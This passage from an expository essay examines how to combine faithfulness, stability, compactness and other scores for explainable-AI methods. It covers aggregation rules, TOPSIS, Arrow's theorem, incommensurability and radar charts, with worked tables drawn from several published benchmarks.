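- geometric mean: the product of the *vⱼ*, each raised to the power *wⱼ*, which for equal weights is the *n*th root of the plain product;
- minimum: the lowest of the *vⱼ*;
- rank average: the method's average place when the evaluator ranks all the methods on each property.

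The fifth, *TOPSIS* (Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution), measures how close each method comes to an ideal one. It first divides every score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores on that property, then multiplies by the weight. Next it constructs an ideal point from the best result on each property and an anti-ideal point from the worst. If *d*⁺ is a method's distance from the ideal point and *d*⁻ its distance from the anti-ideal point, its score is

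closeness = *d*⁻/(*d*⁺ + *d*⁻),

which is 1 at the ideal point and 0 at the anti-ideal point.

Here are three methods whose scores already lie between 0 and 1, with a higher score always better.

| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

P is faithful but long-winded, Q is mediocre on every property, and R is stable but not very faithful. With equal weights, the rules give these results.

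| Rule | P | Q | R | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | P |
| Mean after min–max rescaling | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.58 | R |
| Geometric mean | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 | R |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Q |
| Rank average (lower is better) | 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| TOPSIS | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.53 | Q |

The rules differ mainly in how far P's faithfulness can make up for its length. A rule that allows this is *compensatory*. The mean is fully compensatory, because a gain of 0.1 in faithfulness always offsets a loss of 0.1 in compactness. The geometric mean is compensatory only up to a point. Even with perfect faithfulness and stability, P would score at most 0.58, still behind Q and R. The minimum allows no compensation, so P's other scores do not matter. It also treats 0.5 for compactness as worse than 0.6 for faithfulness, which is meaningful only if the two scales match.

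The geometric mean works poorly with min–max rescaling. Each of the three methods scores worst on at least one property, so each would get a 0 there and a geometric mean of 0. Standard scores are also unsuitable because some are negative.

The rank average produces a tie because each method comes first on one property, second on another and third on the remaining one. It doesn't reflect the size of each lead, so P's lead of 0.35 over Q on faithfulness counts the same as R's lead of only 0.1 over P on stability.

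TOPSIS puts P last mostly because of its first step, which divides each property's scores by a number that grows with their overall size. The compactness scores are lower overall, so TOPSIS divides them by a smaller number (0.81, compared with 1.23 for faithfulness and 1.35 for stability). A difference of 0.1 in compactness therefore counts at least 1.5 times as much as the same difference in either of the other properties, and an evaluator who gives all three equal weights is in effect giving compactness more. Without that step, P would come first with a score of 0.54.

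### When a weighted sum is justified

A weighted sum assumes that a gain on one property is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. This assumption includes *preferential independence*. Suppose someone prefers a faithful explanation with ten features to a less faithful one with three, when both are equally stable. If such preferences don't depend on the shared level of stability, then faithfulness and compactness are preferentially independent of stability. Decision theorists have proved that if there are three or more properties and every pair is preferentially independent of the rest, then, given some technical conditions, a sum can represent her preferences. Each property may need its own curve to convert scores into value, and a plain weighted sum works only if those curves are straight lines. With only two properties, a sum requires a stronger condition.

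A weighted sum can easily accommodate nonlinear scales. The OECD handbook uses the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations ranking of countries, as its running example. The index uses the logarithms of the figures for telephones and electricity, so each further increase adds less to a country's score. An evaluator could do the same for compactness if cutting an explanation from four features to two helps people more than cutting it from 20 to 18. Taking the logarithm of the geometric mean also turns it into a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores.

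No curve applied to plausibility alone can score it correctly, because whether plausibility is good or bad depends on faithfulness. People are more likely to accept a convincing explanation, which is helpful if the explanation is faithful but makes an unfaithful one more harmful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge.

A simple model makes the difference visible. Let *f* be the chance that an explanation is right and *p* the chance that its reader believes it. Count a benefit of 1 when she believes a right explanation, a harm of *h* when she believes a wrong one, and nothing when she does not believe it. The expected value is

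*V* = *p*(*f* − *h*(1 − *f*)).

Treating the faithfulness and plausibility scores as these two chances is a simplification, but it is enough to show how a weighted sum goes wrong. The table uses *h* = 1.

| Faithfulness | Plausibility | Equal-weight sum | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | −0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.18 |

The sum adds 0.30 for higher plausibility in both halves of the table. By the other measure, higher plausibility is an advantage in the top half and a drawback in the bottom half. The value of *f* below which it becomes a drawback depends on the stakes. If believing a wrong explanation does three times as much harm as believing a right one does good, that value is 0.75.

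Changing the weights does not solve this, because any positive weight on plausibility rewards false explanations for being convincing, and any negative weight penalises true ones for it. The geometric mean also rises with plausibility, so it has the same problem. Evaluators can leave plausibility out of the total or use a formula like *V*, in which faithfulness and plausibility are multiplied. The choice is especially important when the total is a training target. In an equal-weight sum, an explanation with 0.3 for faithfulness and 0.9 for plausibility gets the same total as one with 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.3 for plausibility, so training could raise the total by making explanations more convincing even as they became less faithful.

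Other properties interact with faithfulness more weakly. Stability is valuable in a faithful explanation but seems useless in a false one. A weighted sum gives full credit for stability either way, so a constant explanation can score on several properties at once.

### An early composite that measures size

Published composites show how much these choices matter. In 2019, Islam and colleagues proposed an explainability score based on the number of "cognitive chunks", the pieces of information that a person has to relate to one another:

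*E* = *w*₁/*N*ᵢ + *w*₂/*N*ₒ + *w*₃(1 − *I*).

*N*ᵢ is the number of chunks in the input, *N*ₒ is the number in the explanation, and *I* is the strength of the interactions among features, between 0 and 1. The default weights are one third each. They applied the formula to models that predict bankruptcy among mortgage borrowers, using three sets of features: the original set, a selection that matched the traditional criteria for judging credit, and a set of five new features, one for each criterion.

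| Features | Input chunks | Explanation chunks | Interaction | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 30 | 0.556 | 0.17 |
| Selected | 7 | 7 | 0.523 | 0.25 |
| Constructed | 7 | 5 | 0.525 | 0.27 |

Islam and colleagues describe the difference between the first and last rows as a 60% improvement in explainability. Nine tenths of that improvement comes from the two counts. No term measures faithfulness, so a false explanation with five chunks would score the same as a true one with five. Islam and colleagues also observe that SHAP would leave the original model at 0.17, because SHAP does not reduce the number of chunks. The score therefore measures how much a person has to take in, and it cannot help choose between two explanation methods that present the same number of features.

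The reciprocals also weight improvements oddly. Reducing an explanation from 30 chunks to five adds 0.06 to *E*, while reducing it from two to one adds 0.17. Most people can follow two reasons for a refusal, so the score rises most for a cut that few of them need.

### Ranking methods without averaging their scores

Many later studies rescale their metrics and average them. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, argue against this because some metrics have no upper limit, others are correlations, and a few extreme scores can dominate an average. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 20 metrics to 17 methods for making heatmaps, using photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional data. For each metric, they take each method's median score for every combination of network and dataset, average these medians, and rank the methods by that average. They then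 report a method's result on faithfulness as the mean, median and standard deviation of its ranks on the faithfulness metrics.

The standard deviation matters because two methods can have the same average rank even if one varies much more across metrics. DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activity with its activity for a baseline input, while LRP Attention uses the attention weights inside a network. On images, both have an average rank of about 7.5 for faithfulness. DeepLIFT's ranks run from 2 to 14, with a standard deviation of 3.4. LRP Attention comes first on three metrics and 16th or 17th on three others, with a standard deviation of 6.0. A user can expect a fairly good result from DeepLIFT on most metrics, but how well LRP Attention does depends on which metric she trusts.

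Klein and colleagues keep faithfulness, stability and complexity separate. Saifullah and colleagues do too, and also report mean ranks within each criterion. Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients, a version of SHAP, as a first choice because it was consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability. Combining all three criteria would change the outcome. These are Klein and colleagues' average ranks for images, with an overall average that they do not calculate.

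| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Complexity | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 5.7 | 4.2 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 6.3 |

DeepLIFT is ahead overall only because Expected Gradients came last on every complexity metric. Klein and colleagues distrust those metrics, which treat each pixel separately and so give better scores to a few scattered pixels than to one clear region. If the scores were averaged, the least trustworthy of the three criteria would determine the result.

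Ranks avoid the problems of units and extreme scores, but they discard the sizes of the differences. A method can drop five places for being slightly less faithful than five others, but only one place for being far less faithful than one rival. Ranks also depend on which methods are compared, so adding several similar methods can widen a small gap in rank.

### Using a composite to merge explanations

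In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) use composite scores to merge several explanations into one. For each input, they obtain explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchor. Anchor finds a rule such that inputs satisfying it nearly always get the same output. They score each explanation for complexity, stability and faithfulness, and combine its three scores using TOPSIS with equal weights. They then weight each explanation by its combined score. A feature gets 1 point for being ranked first by an explanation, 1/4 for second, 1/9 for third and so on, and the merged explanation ranks the features by their weighted sum of points.

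This table gives the average ranks, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), of the four explanations for ten cases from a German credit dataset.

| Explanation | Complexity | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| LIME | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| SHAP | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The merged explanation is less stable than SHAP and about as faithful, but does much better on complexity. Chatterjee and colleagues mainly wanted it to avoid the worst result on any metric, which it does here. On another credit dataset, however, one version ranked last for faithfulness. That version replaced TOPSIS with EDAS, a rule that compares each option with the average one.

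They tried eight rules for scoring the explanations and report that TOPSIS and EDAS did best, but they give results only for those two. For merging the rankings, they prefer the weighted sum to a Condorcet rule, which compares features two at a time. The evidence for this preference is weak. The Condorcet version did worst on complexity, ranking last or nearly last on all five datasets. But the complexity metric uses only the ranks of the features, so two explanations that rank the same number of features can differ in complexity only if some features are tied. On faithfulness, the weighted sum did better on the three credit datasets and worse on the two health datasets, with only five cases from each dataset. They also evaluate the merged explanation with the same three metrics that set its weights, so the comparison is not an independent test of quality.

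### Changing one weight

A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation with different choices to find out which of them affect the result. Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, built this into their score by reporting it for three weights. They trained language models to classify texts, first on the originals and then on versions that a program had rewritten with random changes to protect the writers' privacy. They then scored each model with

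*CS* = *αF* + (1 − *α*)*E*,

where *F* is a measure of the model's accuracy and *E* the average of four metrics of the faithfulness of its explanations, all after min–max rescaling. The weight *α* is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Privacy is not part of the score, but they compare scores at different levels of protection.

The score is a straight-line function of *α*, so its values at two weights determine *F* and *E*. The table gives *F* and *E* for the original texts and for whichever kind of rewriting scored best at *α* = 0.75. All values are averages over five models and four explanation methods.

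| Dataset | Texts | Accuracy *F* | Faithfulness *E* | *α* = 0.25 | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Original | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.713 | 0.771 | 0.830 |
| News topics | Rewritten | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.786 | 0.834 | 0.881 |
| Film reviews | Original | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.516 | 0.593 | 0.669 |
| Film reviews | Rewritten | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.488 | 0.590 | 0.693 |
| Customer reviews | Original | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.526 | 0.593 | 0.660 |
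| Customer reviews | Rewritten | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.542 | 0.679 | 0.816 |

For news topics, the rewritten texts score higher on both parts, so no weight could reverse the order. For film reviews, the order reverses at a weight of about 0.52. For customer reviews, it would reverse only at a weight below 0.19, which is outside the tested range. The differences are uncertain, especially for film reviews, where the standard deviation across models is around 0.2.

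Dhaini and colleagues conclude that protecting privacy sometimes improves explainability, partly because some rewritten texts outscored the originals. The results for news topics support this conclusion, but those for customer reviews do not. Rewriting the reviews lowered faithfulness but raised accuracy by more, so the composite rose at all three weights. The paper also reports that a higher *α* consistently raises the composite. Because *F* is larger than *E*, giving *F* more weight raises the score even when the models and explanations stay the same.

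### Testing the whole calculation

The OECD handbook recommends testing the effect of changing the rescaling and the aggregation rule as well as the weights, and of leaving out individual indicators. It also says that users should be able to break a composite down into its original parts, as was necessary with the customer reviews.

In the example of P, Q and R, the equal-weight mean puts P first by less than 0.02. If faithfulness and stability split the remaining weight equally, P wins when the weight of compactness is below 0.37, R wins between 0.37 and 0.50, and Q wins above 0.50. Equal weighting gives compactness 0.33, so a small increase is enough to put P out of first place. Across all possible sets of weights, P wins in a little under half, R in about a third, and Q in the rest. An evaluator who reports P as the best method should also say that she gives compactness less than about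 a third of the total weight.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, then combines each method's ratings into a score between 0 and 1 for each relevant article of the AI Act. The weights depend on whether the Act treats a property as mandatory, partial or optional, rather than on anyone's preferences. Here are the ratings for three of the methods.

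| Property | SHAP | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming only features that matter | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Omitting only features that do not matter | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Completeness | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Stability | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Resistance to deliberate manipulation | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Few features | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Level of detail | 3 | 2 | 3 |

SHAP is at least as good as LIME on every property, so no set of weights can put LIME ahead. Anchors can overtake SHAP only because it uses fewer features. If the other six properties share the remaining weight equally, the number of features must have more than 37% of the total weight for Anchors to come out ahead.

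ChatGPT produced a first draft of the ratings, which Sovrano and colleagues revised throughout based on their reading of earlier research. They warn that the ratings are meaningful only relative to the methods compared. SHAP's advantage over LIME is a safer result than the 37%, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. The 37% also assumes that the distance from 3 to 5 for few features is twice the distance from 4 to 5 for naming features that matter, which nobody has established. Taking the weights from the law does not establish it either, because a law can require a property without specifying how much of it would make up for a shortfall in another.

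## When the criteria share no common scale

Whether Anchors or SHAP came out ahead in the AI Act ratings depended on how much faithfulness one step of brevity is worth, which could not be determined from the ratings. The two properties may have no common unit. Lacking a common unit, being unable to compare the two methods, and having to give up some faithfulness for every gain in brevity are separate difficulties, and an evaluator can face any of them without the others.

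### No unit, no comparison, or a conflict

In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang calls two items *incommensurable* when no unit can measure the value of both. She calls them *incomparable* when neither is better than the other, they aren't equally good, and no other positive relation of this sort holds between them. Incomparable items are always incommensurable, because a common unit would rank them, but incommensurable items can often be compared. For example, no unit measures the value of both a new car and a gift to Oxfam, yet the gift may still be morally better. Likewise, an evaluator can prefer an explanation that is far more faithful and one feature longer without having a common unit for faithfulness and length.

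Chang adds that a comparison is always made in some respect. Apples are worse than oranges for preventing scurvy, but saying only that they are "worse" is incomplete. The question "Which explanation is better?" is likewise incomplete until someone says what the explanation is for.

Two properties conflict when improving one makes the other worse, which can happen even when both are measured in the same unit.

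| Choice between two explanations | Common unit? | Comparable? | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is both more faithful and shorter | No | Yes | No |
| One takes a clerk two more minutes to read but saves five minutes of questions later | Yes, minutes | Yes | Yes |
| One is very faithful with 20 features, the other moderately faithful with 3 | No | Perhaps not | Yes |

Completeness and compactness, which Nauta and colleagues suggest might be "diametrical opposites", conflict only when an explanation cannot be improved on both at once. In the bank's four-feature model, the Shapley values were 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so there was 0.8 to be explained. An explanation that names only the home and its insurance covers 25% of this with two features. Replacing both with the repaid loans would cover 50% with one feature, which is more complete and more compact. After that, covering more requires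 naming more features, since the largest two values cover 75%, the largest three 88% and all four 100%.

Some conflicts between criteria have been proven unavoidable. Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that no feature attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements all at once. Better engineering can't remove a proven conflict, though it might remove one that has only been observed in the scores of current methods.

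### The lawyer and the clarinettist

The best-known argument that some options resist comparison uses an example from Joseph Raz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be. So the careers are not better, worse or equal. (Raz used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, which has added to the confusion.)

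Suppose a bank officer can't say whether a very faithful explanation with 20 features is better than a moderately faithful one with three. A colleague then removes a redundant feature from the long explanation. This improves it, but the officer still can't say that it is better than the short one. A composite score cannot represent her view. If it gives the two original explanations the same total, it must score the long one higher after the improvement.

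This suggests a test for whether two explanations that seem tied are really equal, which is to improve one of them slightly. If the improved explanation is now better than the other, the two were probably equal, and if it still isn't better, they were not.

Philosophers disagree about how two options compare when neither seems better and they don't seem equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some think one option is better, but we don't know enough to tell which. John Broome and others think "better" is vague, like "bald", so it can be neither true nor false that one option is better. Ruth Chang thinks such options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She considers Mozart and Michelangelo on a par in creativity, for example.

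The dispute has some practical use. If the officer lacks knowledge, an experiment with applicants might supply it. If "better" is vague, she can make it more precise, for example by deciding that the explanation should help people correct errors in their records. If the explanations are on a par for that purpose too, there is no right exchange rate for more data to reveal.

### Too many rules or none

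Scientists who choose between theories have a similar problem. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, named five criteria for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that two scientists could accept all five, weigh them differently and choose different theories without either being irrational. (Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, separates Kuhn's better-known claims about the incommensurability of whole theories from the idea of values that lack a common unit.)

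Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that "there is no algorithm for choosing" could mean two opposite things. Kuhn meant that there are many acceptable rules for combining the criteria and no neutral way to pick one. It could also mean that no acceptable rule exists. Okasha reaches this second possibility by treating each criterion as a voter that ranks the theories, then applying a theorem about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

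The same substitution works for explanations, with properties as the voters and explanation methods as the candidates. Let ≽₁, …, ≽ₙ be the rankings of the methods by *n* properties, with ties allowed. A rule *F* turns them into one overall ranking,

≽ = *F*(≽₁, …, ≽ₙ),

which has to be *complete* (it orders every pair of methods, or calls them equal) and *transitive* (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). Arrow asked for four more things.

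| Condition | Meaning for explanation methods |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives an overall ranking however the properties rank the methods |
| Weak Pareto | A method that is ahead on every property is ahead overall |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of two methods depends only on how each property orders those two |
| Non-dictatorship | No single property gets its way on every pair, whatever the other properties favour |

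Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule meets all four conditions.

The conditions look harmless, and Okasha defends each of them for theories. One difficulty with the analogy is deciding which criteria count as separate voters. Kuhn noted that Copernicus's astronomy was mathematically simpler than Ptolemy's but took as much work to calculate with. Okasha would split an ambiguous criterion like simplicity into two clear ones. Splitting faithfulness in the same way could give separate votes to infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so faithfulness would have three votes to stability's one. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) describes a continuing debate over whether social choice is the right model for choosing theories at all.

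### A cycle of three methods

Majority rule shows how the trouble arises. Suppose an evaluator has only these rankings of three new methods, again called P, Q and R.

| Property | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | P | Q | R |
| Stability | Q | R | P |
| Compactness | R | P | Q |

P beats Q on faithfulness and compactness, Q beats R on faithfulness and stability, and R beats P on stability and compactness. So whichever method the evaluator picks, another beats it on two of the three properties. Such cycles can arise without being contrived. P, Q and R formed the same cycle in the comparison of five combination rules, with the stability and compactness rankings exchanged.

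With only two candidates, majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, so she might compare the methods two at a time. But the order of the comparisons then decides the result. If she starts with P and Q, P wins and then loses to R. If she starts with Q and R, Q wins and then loses to P. If she starts with R and P, R wins and then loses to Q.

The cycle also helps explain why other rules fail. An overall ranking can't follow two properties against one on all three pairs, because the result would be circular. So unless it ranks all three methods equal, it must follow one property against the other two on some pair. For example, it might put P above R, as only faithfulness does. By the independence condition, the rule must then put P above R whenever the properties split that way over the pair, wherever they rank Q. Arrow's proof compares further sets of rankings. This also covers the case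 where all three methods are equal, and shows that one property decides every pair.

### More information than a ranking

A ranking leaves out how far apart the methods are. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result depends heavily on this omission. Okasha considers Sen's approach, which replaces each voter's ranking with numbers, the most attractive way to avoid that result.

Scoring each property on an interval scale isn't enough to avoid the impossibility. An evaluator might know that P leads Q on faithfulness by twice as much as Q leads R, but she also needs some way to compare faithfulness with compactness. If all the scores had a common scale, which these criteria lack, a plain sum would satisfy the numerical versions of all four conditions. It would also preserve the intent of the independence condition, because the order of two methods would depend only on their own scores.

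Jacob Stegenga, in a reply also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, objected that the criteria for theories rarely allow such comparisons. In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha agreed that this escape from the theorem is available in only some cases, but rejected Stegenga's claim that the criteria must literally share a scale. If each criterion has its own ratio scale and no score is negative, percentage changes can be compared across criteria, which is enough to escape the theorem.

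Multiplying the scores uses this kind of comparison. Suppose method A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.2 for brevity, while method B scores 0.6 and 0.4. Measuring brevity in units half the size would double both brevity scores.

| Rule | A | B | A, new unit | B, new unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The sum reverses the order but the product doesn't, because going from A to B doubles brevity and cuts faithfulness by a third in any unit. However, multiplying requires scales with a true zero. If the evaluator added 1 to both of the original brevity scores, the products would be 1.08 and 0.84, and A would win. Few faithfulness metrics have a zero that means "no faithfulness", so multiplying works for explanations less often than it seems to. It doesn't settle the weights either. Squaring faithfulness before multiplying would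 also satisfy the conditions, and here it would put A ahead. Okasha makes the same point about theories, where avoiding Arrow's result leads back to Kuhn's problem of having many acceptable rules and no way to pick one.

Words can also serve as a common scale. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes such a scale for theories as a way around the impossibility. For explanations, an evaluator might grade each property as poor, fair or good. She then has to decide that "good" stability is worth as much as "good" brevity. This may be easier than choosing an exchange rate, but it is the same sort of decision. *Arrow's theorem and theory choice* (2014) disputes Okasha's diagnosis on different grounds. It accepts that a lack of information causes the impossibility but denies that the problem lies in the input.

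### Rankings that cannot occur

Another option is to drop the requirement that the rule handle every possible set of rankings. Suppose three explanations differ only in length. The order from best to worst is short, medium, long for compactness and long, medium, short for completeness. Ease of use suffers more from extreme length than from extreme brevity, so its order is medium, short, long. The medium explanation beats each of the others on two of the three properties, and there is no cycle.

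The evaluator can rely on this only if they know before scoring that the properties will follow such a pattern. It fails as soon as the methods differ in more than length.

According to Okasha, Michael Morreau used a version of this idea to argue that Arrow's theorem doesn't threaten science. The data might have favoured either of two theories, but a theory with fewer free parameters than its rival could not have had more. Simplicity can therefore rank a given set of theories in only one way, and a rule for combining the criteria needn't handle any other simplicity ranking. Okasha accepted most of this but replied that the theorem also holds for many restricted sets of rankings, so Morreau still had to show that his restriction is enough to avoid it.

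John Weymark has since settled part of the question. He showed that some rule meets the other conditions when there are two criteria, one fixed and one free to vary, and no ties. But among any three options, at least one pair is decided by one criterion alone.

Morreau's argument is weaker for explanation methods than for theories. The length of a finished explanation is fixed, but a method may produce long explanations for one model and short ones for another. The ranking of methods by compactness can therefore vary from model to model, and a benchmark has to handle every ranking that results.

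### Irrelevant methods

Many benchmarks drop the independence condition, though their papers usually don't mention it. Klein and colleagues, for example, use average ranks. Averaging ranks always gives a complete and transitive order, and no property is a dictator, so it must violate independence by Arrow's theorem.

Adding a fourth method, S, to the three in the cycle shows how. S ranks directly behind R on every property, as a slightly worse copy of R would. These are the average ranks, where lower is better.

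| Methods compared | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1.33 | 1.67 | – | – |
| P, Q and R | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| P, Q, R and S | 2.67 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

P starts ahead of Q, then ties with it, then falls behind, even though their order on each property never changes. This happens because the two additions rank between them on stability, the only property where Q is better, and so widen Q's lead there.

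This matters in practice for a benchmark like Klein and colleagues', whose 17 methods include several closely related ones, such as GradCAM and GradCAM++. An average rank from that benchmark describes a method's place among those 17. Someone choosing between two of them should compare just those two on the underlying metrics.

### Discarding what is worse all round

An evaluator can also give up completeness and leave some pairs of methods unranked. The simplest such order uses *Pareto dominance*. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. Here are five methods for explaining loan refusals, with invented scores in three different units.

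| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Stability (higher is better) | Features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 12 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 6 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.90 | 4 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.75 | 5 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.60 | 14 |

C dominates D, and both A and B dominate E, so the evaluator can discard D and E without any exchange rates, whatever the units. A, B and C remain because none of them dominates another. Dominance would not have eliminated anything from the cycle of P, Q and R either.

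Dominance settles fewer comparisons as the list of properties grows. If the rankings on each property were independent and had no ties, the chance that one of two methods would be ahead on every property would be 1 in 4 for three properties and 1 in 2,048 for twelve. Real properties are correlated, so the true chance is higher, but a long list still makes bad methods hard to rule out. The constant explanation, which names the same feature for every applicant, is again hard to beat. However unfaithful it is, no method can dominate it without being just as stable and brief, so a separate requirement has to exclude it.

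### Putting one property first

A *priority order* ranks methods by the most important property and uses the next one only to break ties. In Arrow's terms, the first property is a dictator. Okasha notes that such rules meet Arrow's other three conditions, and that strict empiricists might welcome a rule that puts fit with the data first. He rejects that rule because data contain noise, and a theory that fits every random fluctuation is not the best theory.

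Faithfulness scores are noisy too. Ranking by faithfulness first puts A above B in the table, and would do so even if A's lead were only 0.001, although B is more stable and half as long.

Treating small differences as ties, an obvious fix, can bring back the cycle. Suppose differences below 0.05 count as ties, and compactness breaks them.

| Explanation | Faithfulness | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.90 | 9 |
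| Medium | 0.86 | 6 |
| Short | 0.82 | 3 |

Medium ties with Long on faithfulness and beats it on length. Short beats Medium in the same way. But Long leads Short by 0.08 on faithfulness, which is too much to count as a tie, so Long beats Short and completes a cycle. Fixed bands, such as 0.80 to 0.85 and 0.85 to 0.90, avoid the cycle, but they arbitrarily separate 0.849 from 0.851.

A looser priority applies to the design of explanations. Nauta and colleagues report Bernease Herman's proposal to optimise correctness and completeness first, without trying to simplify, and only then adapt the explanation to people's abilities and preferences. The second step may make the explanation less faithful, but a developer can measure how much by comparing it with the unsimplified version.

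### What holds across a range of weights

People who can't agree on an exchange rate may still agree on limits. Suppose everyone at the bank accepts that a point of stability is worth between 0.5 and 1 point of faithfulness, and that each extra feature costs between 0.005 and 0.02 points. If *s* and *c* are these two rates, a method's value is

*V* = faithfulness + *s* × stability − *c* × features,

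and the differences between the remaining methods are

*V*(B) − *V*(A) = −0.05 + 0.10*s* + 6*c*,

*V*(B) − *V*(C) = 0.15 − 0.10*s* − 2*c*,

*V*(A) − *V*(C) = 0.20 − 0.20*s* − 8*c*.

These functions are linear, so it is enough to check the extreme values of *s* and *c*. At any rates within the limits, B leads A by at least 0.03 and C by at least 0.01. The difference between A and C ranges from 0.06 in A's favour to 0.16 in C's. The bank can therefore report that B is best and that the order of A and C depends on the rates.

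A and C are now like Raz's two careers. Cutting A from 12 features to 11 improves it, but A still scores higher than C under some weights in the range and lower under others. A range of weights can therefore represent the bank officer's hesitation, which a single set could not.

Widening the limits leaves more pairs unranked. If the bank allowed every positive rate, it could rank pairs only by dominance. Narrowing the limits ranks more pairs but makes the result depend more on whoever chose them. B's lead over C is already small, since at *s* = 1 a penalty of 0.03 per feature would put C ahead.

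### Profiles, radar charts and labels

The evaluator can also publish each method's scores from the table without combining them. Nauta and colleagues suggest presenting them as a radar chart or a set of consumer labels, an idea they take from Christin Seifert and colleagues. Nauta and colleagues consider any trade-off acceptable if the people who make it give sufficient reasons.

A radar chart has one axis per property, all starting from the same centre. It marks each score on its axis and joins neighbouring marks to form a polygon. Readers easily take a bigger polygon for a better explanation. But for *n* evenly spaced axes with scores *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, the area is

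area = ½ sin(360°/*n*) × (*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*r*₃ + … + *r*ₙ*r*₁),

which multiplies each score by its neighbours. The area therefore depends on the order of the axes. Take an explanation with two scores of 1 and two of 0.2.

| Scores in order around the chart | Area |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.72 |
| 1, 0.2, 1, 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 (another explanation) | 0.72 |

The first explanation looks as good as one that scores 0.6 on everything when its strong properties are side by side, but little more than half as good when they are apart, even though its scores haven't changed. Using the same order for every method doesn't solve this, because methods whose strong properties happen to be adjacent still get larger shapes. Twelve axes allow almost 20 million different orders, not counting rotations and mirror images.

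Area also exaggerates differences, since halving every score cuts the area to a quarter. The chart needs all the scores on comparable axes with the better end outward, so it requires the rescaling that a profile was meant to avoid. A table or a row of separate bars avoids the misleading area, and a table can keep the original units.

Labels are easier to read than a chart, but grades need cutoffs, and two methods on either side of a cutoff may be almost identical. Grading each property separately still preserves the profile, while a single overall grade would be a composite score with most of its detail removed.

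### What to report beside the scores

A profile is hard to interpret unless the reader knows the choices behind it, such as the baseline input. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions.

| Part | Item | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 1 | The model, its training and the output that the attribution explains |
| Question | 2 | What counts as a feature, and how the display alters the numbers |
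| Question | 3 | The baseline input or set of baselines |
| Method | 4 | What it means for a feature to be absent |
| Method | 5 | The path or sampling scheme used in the calculation |
| Method | 6 | Which axioms the method satisfies and which it doesn't |
| Method | 7 | Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty |
| Evidence | 8 | The result of at least one check that randomizes the model or the data |
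| Evidence | 9 | At least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability |
| Evidence | 10 | Known ways the method can fail in this setting |

They illustrate it with a credit risk model that uses 14 features. The sample report specifies the 1,000 reference cases, an infidelity of 0.012, and the noise used to compute it. It also includes a warning that the method may understate the joint effect of income and debt-to-income ratio, because their correlation is 0.71. It contains no stability metric, although item 9 calls for one. The reason may be that the item's summary version reads "faithfulness *or* stability". The report for their second example, an image classifier, includes both.

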